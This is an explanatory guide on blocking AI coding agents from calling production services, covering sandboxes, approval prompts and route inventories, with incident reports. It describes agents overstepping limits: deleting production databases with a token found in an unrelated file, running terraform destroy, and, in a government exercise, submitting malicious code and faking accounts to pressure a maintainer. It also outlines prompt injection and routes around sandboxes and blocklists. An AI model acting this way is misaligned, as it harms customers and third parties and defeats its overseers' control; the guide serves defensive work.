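# Keeping AI coding agents from calling production services: how to block live network calls, where the block fails, and how to check

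## What a live call is and what stands between an agent and production

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing checkout test", and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The agent often works on the developer's machine. Unless something limits them, its commands can access much of what the developer can, including saved passwords, the company network and command-line tools already logged in to a cloud account.

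Other people depend on some of the systems an agent can reach. Software teams usually run several copies of a product. Production is the copy that customers use, and it holds their real data. Staging resembles production as closely as the team can manage, so that the team can try out a release before customers get it. A test environment is a disposable copy, often on one laptop, with made-up data that anyone can wipe. These labels are not always reliable, since a staging copy that holds the real customer list and sends mail through the production account can email real customers.

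An endpoint is the network address where a service, an interface or a database accepts connections, and a production endpoint is one with real data or real users behind it. Most endpoints also require a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on the service. The address alone does not always distinguish production from test, because some payment companies use the same address for both and only the key determines whether a call moves real money.

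A live call is any connection to a running outside service. This includes calls to staging, though a mistake there usually does less harm than one in production.

### From the model's text to a network connection

A language model produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. For the tool named "shell", the arguments include the command, the working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

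Suppose the tool call contains `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The harness checks this string against its permission rules, then runs it as a child process, which is a program that another program launches and that normally inherits its settings. OpenAI's sample code for a home-made harness does this in a few dozen lines that start the process, collect its output, and kill it and anything it launched if time runs out. Next, npm looks up what "test" stands for in the project's files and starts a test runner, which loads the shop's own code. That code reads a hostname and password from a setting called `DATABASE_URL` and opens a connection. If the setting holds the production address, the tests are now running against the customers' database, even though the model's command contained no address.

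The output then goes back into the prompt, so if the model runs on a provider's servers, even a read-only query sends every row it prints to that provider.

Egress is the network traffic that leaves the environment in which the agent's commands run. The harness also has its own traffic. Codex, for example, contacts a model server at every step, so cutting off the whole machine would usually stop the agent along with its commands. A useful block has to restrict the commands' traffic without cutting off the harness. The common tool for this is a sandbox, a set of limits on files, network and privileges that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a process and its children. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, git, package managers and test runners that Codex starts all inherit its limits. Where commands need some network access, an egress proxy can run outside the sandbox. All permitted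 traffic must pass through this program, which checks each destination against an allowlist, the list of hosts that commands may reach.

Some actions don't go through the shell. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to separate programs that supply tools. These programs, called MCP servers, can run locally or remotely. If a developer has connected one to the company database, the model can call a query tool instead of a shell command, and the MCP server opens the connection. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool and that MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code has a similar split between file tools that run inside the harness and child processes such as Python and git, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

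### Calls that are hard to see

The easiest live call to recognise is one the agent types out, such as `curl https://api.example.com/orders`, which sends a request over HTTP, the web's protocol. Database clients commonly use their own protocols, so a filter that watches only web traffic misses them. Command-line tools also send requests in normal use. `kubectl get pods` looks like it lists local information, but it queries a computing cluster's control server. `terraform plan` previews changes to cloud infrastructure, and it normally asks the cloud provider for the current state of the resources it manages. Anthropic's sandboxing documentation warns that many command-line tools don't work unless they can reach particular hosts.

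Even reading a file can be a live call. On Windows, a path such as `\\server\share\file` names another computer. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, looking up such a path can contact that computer and send it the user's Windows credentials, and in most modes Claude Code asks before such a read even where a rule allows reading in general. A restriction based on a list of suspicious commands will miss calls like these, because a call is live if it opens a connection, whatever command made it.

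### Instructions, approval prompts and enforcement

The easiest restriction to add is a written instruction such as "Never connect to the production database." A developer can put it in the request or in a project file such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing guidance for Claude Code. Either way, the model receives it as more text. The instruction works if it is still in the model's input when the model chooses an action, and if the model treats that action as covered and gives the instruction more weight than the rest of the input. In a long session, Codex replaces older conversation with a summary, so a warning from the first hour may survive only in condensed form.

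*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats instruction files as suggestions, because only the model enforces them and later text can override them. The paper covers general-purpose assistants, not coding agents, but Anthropic's documentation describes the same limit for CLAUDE.md, which shapes what the model attempts without changing what the harness permits.

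Instructions can still change behaviour a great deal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks with traps nearby, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production credentials. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the passage was present, but did so at a rate of 17.1% when it was absent. Qu and colleagues take this as a warning about benchmark design, since an agent given a stated boundary no longer has to infer one. The result also gives developers a good reason to write the boundary down, but a written boundary is not enough to rely on, because an agent that has mistaken the production database for a test copy will break the rule without seeing any conflict.

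An approval prompt lets a person decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This works only if the prompt appears, its text shows what the command will do, and somebody reads it. Often the text doesn't show enough. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation is for `npm test`, with the description "Run the test suite", and a prompt like that wouldn't reveal the database connection traced above.

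The bigger problem is that users often don't read the prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because Anthropic published them to support its own replacement for prompts and the testers were not working on their own code. But a routine test command that uses a wrong address from a settings file is much harder to spot than these planted commands.

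Often no prompt appears. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had set a standing permission for shell commands. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any Python or Node script.

The reviewer can also be a second model, which has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most non-enterprise plans since August 14, 2026. In the same experiment, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output. A production hostname that appeared only in a file the agent opened would therefore not reach the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

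Harnesses also let a developer forbid certain commands, for example with a deny rule for `curl`. The harness enforces the rule without consulting the model, but it checks only the text of the command. Anthropic's documentation warns that the rule misses the same program when the command gives its full path or wraps it inside another shell, and a Python script can open a connection with no mention of `curl`. Rashidi's (2026) survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports a test of 1,709 command blocklists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

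Enforcement by the environment blocks the connection itself. `npm test` starts, the database library tries to connect, and the attempt fails, regardless of what the model intended or whether anyone was watching. For this to work, the block must be switched on, cover the process making the call, and have the right exceptions. Codex blocks network access for commands by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version has a setup phase, when the environment can download dependencies, and an agent phase, when the model issues commands and the network is off unless the developer enables it. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and if it cannot start, Claude Code by default prints a warning and runs commands without it. In any sandbox, an allowlist that includes the production host will let production calls through.

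Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask for permission. In practice, the two tend to overlap. When a sandbox stops a command, both Codex and Claude Code can ask for permission to run it outside the sandbox. If a developer leaves that option enabled, the sandbox is only as strong as the approval prompt.

### Why an agent makes a call nobody wanted

Sometimes the cause is an honest mistake about what an action will touch. Suppose a project's tests delete all orders before each run to start clean, and the last developer left the default settings pointing at the live database. An agent asked to run the tests uses those defaults and deletes the live orders. A new employee could do the same. An instruction to stay away from production would not have helped, because the agent did not know the tests would reach it, and an approval prompt would have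 shown an ordinary test command.

Prompt injection is different because somebody intends the harm. Anthropic defines it as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. For example, a stranger might file a bug report on a public project that includes a line telling AI assistants to confirm the fix by issuing a refund through the live payment service. The agent has to read the report to fix the bug, which puts the stranger's line in the same prompt as the developer's instructions. A written prohibition is weakest here because the injected text competes with it.

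In the remaining case, the model exceeds what the user permitted while pursuing its task. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it falls outside what the request authorised, explicitly or by implication, and either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had marked in advance as sensitive. Say a developer asks why one customer's invoice shows the wrong total. The test database has no such customer, so the agent finds an old settings file with the production password, logs in and looks up the record. Its diagnosis may well be correct, but nobody authorised it to log in to production.

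*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that generated scenarios specifically to draw out overeager behaviour, found that about one in five harmless tasks (19.51%) triggered it. Neither benchmark gives a rate for production calls in everyday work, because both use scenarios designed to tempt the agent and count other oversteps, such as deleting files. The comparison between harnesses is more useful. Qu and colleagues found rates of 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, against 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing. The same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

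Anthropic's account of auto mode adds a fourth possible cause, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, and prescribes blocking the action whatever the cause. The reason, according to Rashidi's survey, is that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if nothing limits what its commands can reach, and an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing from an action the system refuses.

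## What goes wrong when an agent calls production while writing code

The damage from a live call depends more on what the service does with it than on why the agent made it. Deleted records are the obvious danger, but calls that only read data or that fail can also do harm.

### What a live call can cost

Some calls to production have permanent effects. Git, which records saved versions of the code, can usually undo an agent's bad edit to a file. But an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it, and a refund paid to the wrong person comes back only if that person returns it. Trial and error is a fine way for an agent to work when mistakes do no harm, but in production the first mistake may do damage that can't be undone.

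Data from a read-only query reaches the model's provider, and it can also end up in the project's repository. An agent that needs sample data for a test may save a real response to a file and commit it, and then everyone with access to the code has the customers' names and addresses. Deleting the file later doesn't help much, because git keeps the old version.

Production also holds text that strangers wrote, such as reviews, support tickets and user names. An agent that fetches fifty real reviews to debug a review page also reads any prompt injection in them. Other agents can write such text too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing accounts and files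 it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

Some of these calls also affect people outside the company. If a test suite makes 200 requests to a partner's service and the agent runs it 40 times in an afternoon, the partner receives 8,000 requests that no customer wanted. The partner may charge for them, or may slow down or suspend the company's key, which real purchases may also depend on. Cleaning up takes time as well. After its exercise, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

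Live calls also make tests less informative. A test should show whether the code is right, but when it calls a live service, the result also depends on that day's stock levels, outages and usage limits. A developer who sees a sudden failure might check whether the service is down. An agent told to make the tests pass may instead rewrite working code. A misleading pass is harder to notice than a misleading failure. For example, a test may pass only because a particular customer has an open order, then fail a month later when the order closes. This problem remains even if every call is read-only and the data is harmless.

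### PocketOS: a staging task and a production volume

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental companies. The date comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Crane. It places the deletion one day after a 23 April announcement by Railway, which hosted the database. Many outlets give a different date.

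According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the disk space that holds a database's files. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a `curl` command that sent a single delete request to Railway's API. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data.

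The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's count, and also removed the volume's backups. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the API carried out the deletion at once. The details about the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds come only from Crane.

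The evidence for the agent's reasons is weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautioned that Crane's story depends heavily on this self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable. A model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, and it may not match what produced the action. In the same reply, the agent quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited destructive *git* commands but didn't mention deleting a volume through a hosting company's API, which is arguably much worse. Crane nevertheless presents the case as a violation of explicit safety rules.

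Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab lists kinds with narrower access, some limited to a single project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice between them obvious.

Reports also differ on recovery, mostly because they appeared at different times. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treated the most recent three months of data as permanently lost. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

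PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through the dashboard.

Keeping that token off the machine would have stopped the deletion. Blocking Railway's API would have stopped it too, unless the staging task needed Railway. In that case, the developer would have had to allow the API's address, which accepts commands for both staging and production.

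### Prisma and Supabase: the wrong database in the disposable slot

Prisma is a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with an application's code. It records each change to the tables as a migration, a file of database commands that run in order. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma need a second database, called the shadow database. According to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking, and replays the whole migration history there to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma normally creates and removes the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that. The user then has to supply an address, and Prisma will wipe whatever database it finds there.

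The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a 28 July case in which that address was the production one. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent admitting that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. A developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code. The developer had connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and had let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

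The agent wrote some temporary scripts and ran several Prisma commands, including `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The agent passed it the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, its user accounts and its reviews. A few minutes later, the agent broke off its normal progress reports to say it had to stop and check for damage.

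This story rests on one Reddit user's post. Later reports add explanation but little independent evidence, and one listed in the AI Incident Database dates the event to early August, although Antipov had already published on 30 July. According to the database entry, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov writes that the backups saved only part of it, and that the developer had to refill the rest from other sources and do an unplanned rebuild of the site. Both accounts can be true, because the developer could have restored most of the content without getting all of it from backups.

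According to *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, Prisma already detected when an agent such as Claude Code had launched it and required explicit confirmation before `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database. But the July agent used `migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, so a person approving commands one at a time could easily have let it through.

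A network rule blocking the agent's commands from connecting to the production database would have prevented this incident. Prisma would have failed to reach its supposed shadow database and printed an error. The agent would then have needed its own database, and Prisma now advises agents to create one for each task instead of using whatever address is in the project's settings file.

Madden blames tools rather than agents for such losses, and argues that better warnings won't prevent them because an agent trying to finish a command will often follow the error message's hint about how to override the warning. Prisma 8 therefore has no shadow database and no reset command. Madden is promoting a product, but the argument is sound for this accident, which could not have happened without a shadow database. The argument doesn't cover everything an agent might do with a database password, and Madden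 accepts that no tool can stop a program that has the password from connecting directly.

The problem also occurs with models other than Anthropic's. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro describes losing an entire Supabase database during an attempt to fix an administrator's login. The agent's explanation was that it had been trying to reset a password. This is again one user's account, and the main evidence for the cause is the agent's own explanation.

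### Replit, a lost AWS setup and a government test

In an early case from July 2025 that is still often cited, an agent on Replit, a service for building software in the browser, wiped a production database during a code freeze. A freeze is a team's agreement to change nothing, and it did not block the agent's connection to the database. Giving the agent a separate development database, with no route to the live one, would have prevented the loss.

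The next loss happened on 26 February 2026, although accounts often date it to March, when the story spread. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how he used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, which keeps a "state file" listing everything it has created. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from an existing platform for online courses, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

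Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare it with the new one. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and didn't stop it. Terraform deleted everything listed in the file, including the database of two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups.

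AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. He had upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He has since stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands, a restriction that would have prevented the loss. He has also considered separate accounts for development and production. An ordinary network block would have been awkward because the task was to change things on AWS. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

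In AISI's July exercise, the agents were attempting a security challenge rather than building a product. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

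In the worst case, described in an October report (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were too unusual to indicate how often an agent fixing a web shop would do something similar. In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A developer therefore can't rely on an agent to recognise a real system, or to hold back if it does.

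Installing the tools beforehand and running the exercise without internet access would have stopped these actions but made the exercise somewhat less realistic. AISI now requires a specific justification before it turns on internet access. It said in its October report that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### The case for letting the agent call the real service

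These incidents became known because they went badly, so they don't show how often live calls cause harm. A developer could fairly object that a few disasters are a poor reason to give up something useful every day. Live calls are useful because documentation is often wrong or out of date, services change, and a stand-in for a service behaves only as its author thought the real one did.

In early April 2026, for example, someone who had read about Railway's 48-hour recovery period might have built a stand-in that allowed every deletion to be undone, but the real API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that deletion was permanent, so a stand-in based on that warning would have been correct at the time. It would have become wrong within days of the PocketOS incident, when Railway changed the API to delay deletions by 48 hours.

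The difficulty is greater when the agent writes both the code and the stand-in. Suppose it writes code that sends amounts in dollars to a payment service that expects cents. It will make the same mistake in the stand-in, so every test will pass, but a customer who buys something for $50 will be charged 50 cents. One call to the payment company's test system would have exposed the error.

Some work can hardly be done offline. Grigorev's agent could not have found the duplicate servers without querying AWS.

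Giving the agent a read-only production credential would have prevented all the deletions above. It would not stop data leaks, hostile text reaching the agent, or tests whose results change from day to day. Allowing only commands that look like reads is less safe than a read-only credential, because that rule would probably have allowed `prisma migrate diff`.

Somebody has to check the code against the real service before release, but the agent doesn't have to do it while writing the code. The agent can work with stand-ins and list what it assumed about the service, such as the unit for payments. Then a person, or an automated job with its own credential, makes a few chosen calls, using the provider's test system if there is one. The agent gets the results with any customer data removed, and corrects the code and the stand-in offline. A person can even answer the question about Railway's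 deletions safely this way, by creating an empty volume in a spare project and deleting it.

Madden describes a planned service that would do this for database changes. It would copy the production database, apply the migration to the copy in isolation and report whether it worked, so the agent would never need the power to change production. When Madden wrote in July 2026, Prisma had announced the service only for databases it hosts itself.

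A separate step is slower and takes somebody's time, and the agent may build a lot on a wrong assumption before anyone notices. That may be more trouble than it is worth for a prototype with no users and no real data, but a developer should be sure that both conditions hold, since even a personal project like the Supabase site had user accounts to lose.

Supervision can also fail. Grigorev was following along when the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, and its explanation convinced him to approve the command without reviewing a list of what it would delete. Seeing the course database on that list would have made the command much harder to approve. He now has Terraform produce the list first, reads it and runs the command himself.

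## Listing every route to production and deciding which to close

In several of these incidents, the agent reached production by a route that nobody had recognized. At PocketOS, the agent used a web-domain token from an unrelated file. On the Supabase site, it used the production database's address, which was stored in a slot meant for disposable copies. A team that blocks only the connections it remembers will miss routes like these, so it should first list every route. Each entry should give a starting point (something the agent can run or influence), a destination in production, and whatever currently blocks the connection.

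An imaginary web shop with two developers charges cards through a payment service, sends receipts through an email service and keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database. The production database has a private address, 10.0.4.12, which works only inside the company's network. The developers use a coding agent on their laptops and keep the code on GitHub, where a push to the main branch starts an automated job that updates the live site.

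### Making the inventory

The developers start by listing the destinations. For each of the three services, they write down the address, the protocol, the credential it needs and the worst thing a single call could do. For the shop, the worst might be issuing a real refund, messaging every customer or emptying the orders table. Settings files and hosting dashboards hold most of the addresses, and searching the code for hostnames usually finds a few more.

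Next, the developers list what they can reach from their own terminals, since an agent without a sandbox could reach the same things. The list should include command-line tools that are already logged in, private network connections and programs listening on local ports, which `lsof -i -P -n` prints on macOS and Linux. They should make this list outside any agent session, because the output of an agent's commands goes to the model's provider. For the same reason, the list should include the names of credentials but not their values.

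They then list everything that can act during a session, including programs that the harness starts without a request from the model. They look in the harness's settings, its MCP configuration and the repository's automated jobs.

Logs can reveal routes missing from the inventory, such as an MCP server that nobody listed. OpenAI uses Codex's logs to see which tools and MCP servers its staff use, and the logs also record approval decisions and network blocks. But logs show only the routes that somebody has already used, so they can't replace the inventory. The inventory also goes out of date whenever someone adds an MCP server or an automated job.

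### Routes that are easy to leave out

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as after every file edit. According to Anthropic, hooks, local MCP servers and various helper programs in Claude Code run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. Suppose one of the shop's developers has a hook that runs `npm test` after each edit, and the test settings contain the production database's address. The sandbox blocks the database connection when the model runs the tests, but the hook runs the same tests outside the sandbox and connects to production.

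Some MCP servers run on someone else's machine. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for companies that build their own agents, connections to MCP servers can start from the customer's environment or, for remote servers, from OpenAI's service. Connections from OpenAI's service don't pass through the customer's firewall, so the customer can only close that route by disconnecting the server or limiting what its credential can do.

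Built-in web tools have their own rules. The sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit Claude Code's fetch tool, but a rule that lets the fetch tool read a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed shell commands. If a developer allows `*.payments.example` so the agent can read the payment company's documentation, the shop's tests can reach `api.payments.example` too. Codex searches stored copies of web pages by default, but searches live pages when a developer runs it with full access.

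An agent that controls a browser can use any account the developer is logged in to. For the shop, that includes the payment company's dashboard, where the agent could issue a refund without an API key. Claude Code's screen control works on the real desktop and asks permission for each application, so approving the browser may give the agent access to every account logged in there.

Setup scripts have network access so they can install packages, but they may also contain other steps. If the shop's script also runs database migrations, it will connect to whichever database is listed in its settings.

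A tunnel makes a remote service appear on the developer's own machine. One of the shop's developers keeps a tunnel open so that `localhost:5433` leads to the production database. The address looks harmless because `localhost` is a computer's name for itself, but a rule that allows all local connections would let the agent reach production. Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct connections to local ports by default, which also stops the tests from reaching a harmless test database on the same laptop. On macOS, a setting opens all local ports, including the tunnel's. On Linux, the setting has no effect, and Anthropic advises running the command outside the sandbox, where it has no network limits. With either workaround, a developer who only wants a working test database can easily reopen the route to production. It is simpler to close the tunnel before the session starts.

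A private address can also be a route to production, even though people outside the organisation can't reach it. When Codex's network proxy is on, it blocks any hostname that resolves to a private address, even if the hostname matches the allowlist, whereas Claude Code will connect once the hostname is on its allowlist. Codex's proxy is off by default, and if a developer turns on network access without it, commands have unrestricted access.

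Moving the agent to the cloud doesn't always remove these routes. Pertschuk's *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* says that Cursor's cloud agents can now run on machines inside a customer's network, next to internal services. A Claude Code session that a developer follows in a browser may also be running on that developer's laptop. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that these Remote Control sessions use the laptop's network and files.

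A Unix socket is a connection point that looks like a file and links programs on one machine. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, takes commands through such a socket. If an agent's command can reach Docker's socket, it can have Docker start a container outside the sandbox, with its own network access. Anthropic warns that allowing this socket effectively gives access to the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter.

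Every exception to the sandbox should have its own line in the inventory. Codex has rules that let chosen commands run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code has a list of excluded commands. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so developers often need to exclude `docker compose`, but the agent can edit the file that defines what that command starts. In Claude Code, a rule that pre-approves all `curl` commands also lets the agent retry a blocked one outside the sandbox without a prompt. On Windows, Anthropic advises against enabling WebDAV, an old way of opening remote files over the web, because it may let Claude Code contact other machines without going through the permission system.

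Finally, a push can start an automated job on another machine, and that job often has production credentials. A sandbox on the laptop doesn't restrict the job, so the developers have to control either the push or what the job may do with unreviewed code.

### What each product's restriction covers

All four products below restrict shell commands, but *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of local sandboxes, points out that part of every agent runs outside the sandbox. The Codex entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Claude Code entries from Anthropic's sandboxing documentation, and the Cursor entries from Cornelißen. Copilot's cloud agent runs in an environment that GitHub hosts. GitHub's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which excludes MCP servers and setup steps and, by implication, hooks and built-in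 web tools. GitHub's firewall page has no date, but it covers organisation-wide settings that GitHub announced on 3 April 2026 in *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*.

"Inside" means the restriction applies to the route. A team should treat "unconfirmed" as outside until it has tested the route. The date at the top of a column applies to every entry without its own date. The rows on local ports, private addresses and Unix sockets cover connections made by shell commands.

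| Route | Codex (May 2026) | Claude Code (October 2026) | Copilot cloud agent (April 2026 or later) | Cursor (8 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the processes they start | Inside by default, with the network off | Inside once the user turns the sandbox on; outside on native Windows | Inside by default, with package sources open | Mostly inside; commands the user has approved in advance run outside |
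| MCP servers | Outside (2026) | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hooks and helper programs | Unconfirmed | Outside | Outside | Unconfirmed |
| Web search and fetch | Separate setting; stored pages by default | Outside; permission rules apply | Outside | Unconfirmed |
| Browser or screen control | Unconfirmed | Outside; one prompt per application | Outside when it runs through an MCP server | Unconfirmed |
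| Setup scripts | Outside; the cloud setup phase is online | Unconfirmed for cloud sessions (undated) | Outside | Unconfirmed |
| Local ports | Inside, unless network access is on without the proxy | Inside | Unconfirmed, but the developer's laptop is out of reach | Unconfirmed |
| Private addresses | Inside, unless network access is on without the proxy | Inside, but an allowed internal hostname connects | Inside, but an administrator can allow internal hosts | Inside for sandboxed commands |
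| Unix sockets | Inside when the proxy is on | Inside on Linux only with the optional filter | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Jobs that a push starts | Outside; the push itself needs network access | Outside; a rule can force a prompt before each push | Outside | Outside |

On 7 October 2026, GitHub made a Copilot sandbox for developers' own machines generally available. According to Cornelißen, the user has to turn the sandbox on, but local MCP servers then run inside it by default, unlike the Copilot cloud agent's. On Windows, the sandbox's network protection works only for programs that respect the proxy settings.

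A repository's administrator can also change these defaults by switching off the cloud agent's firewall or adding hosts to its allowlist, unless the organisation's owner has locked the settings. GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

A team can cover most of the outside routes by running the harness, its hooks and its local MCP servers together in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends. A team can also sandbox a single program, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example with an MCP server. With everything in one container, a forgotten hook can do much less harm, but the inventory is still worth making because remote MCP servers and jobs on GitHub run outside the container. The team also has to decide what the container may reach, since a container with access to the company's network can still connect to the production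 database.

### A rule for each phase

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of giving an agent access into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The same division helps developers decide which routes to close first. The shop's hook runs after every edit and could wipe the orders table, so it comes first. The agent is much less likely to issue a refund in the payment dashboard, but a separate browser profile with no logins is easy to set up, so the developers should close that route too. The agent will probably read public documentation every day, but they can leave most of that access open.

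Installing packages and releasing the shop both need connections that the agent doesn't need while writing code, so a single rule for every phase would be too strict or too loose. The shop therefore separates setup from the agent phase, as Codex's cloud version does, and adds two more phases, a supervised integration test and release. A developer reads the setup script before it runs. Codex also removes the secrets configured for setup before the agent phase begins. During the integration test, a person makes the few chosen calls to real services. At release, an automated job puts reviewed code into production.

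During the agent phase, nothing the model can start or influence may connect to an outside service. The two exceptions are the harness's own connection to the model and the fetch tool's access to a short list of documentation sites. The local test database remains available because it holds only made-up data. The table applies this rule to each destination.

| Destination | Setup | Agent phase | Supervised integration test | Release |
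|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow for the build |
| Local test database | Allow | Allow | Allow | Not needed |
| Payment service, test mode | Refuse | Refuse | Allow chosen calls | Refuse |
| Payment service, live mode | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow for the live shop |
| Email service | Refuse | Refuse | Allow messages to the developers' own addresses | Allow for the live shop |
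| Production database | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow for the live shop and reviewed migrations |
| GitHub | Allow downloading the code | Refuse | Refuse | Allow after a developer's review |

If the payment service uses the same host for test and live mode, a network rule can't allow test calls and block live ones, so the integration test must have only a test key.

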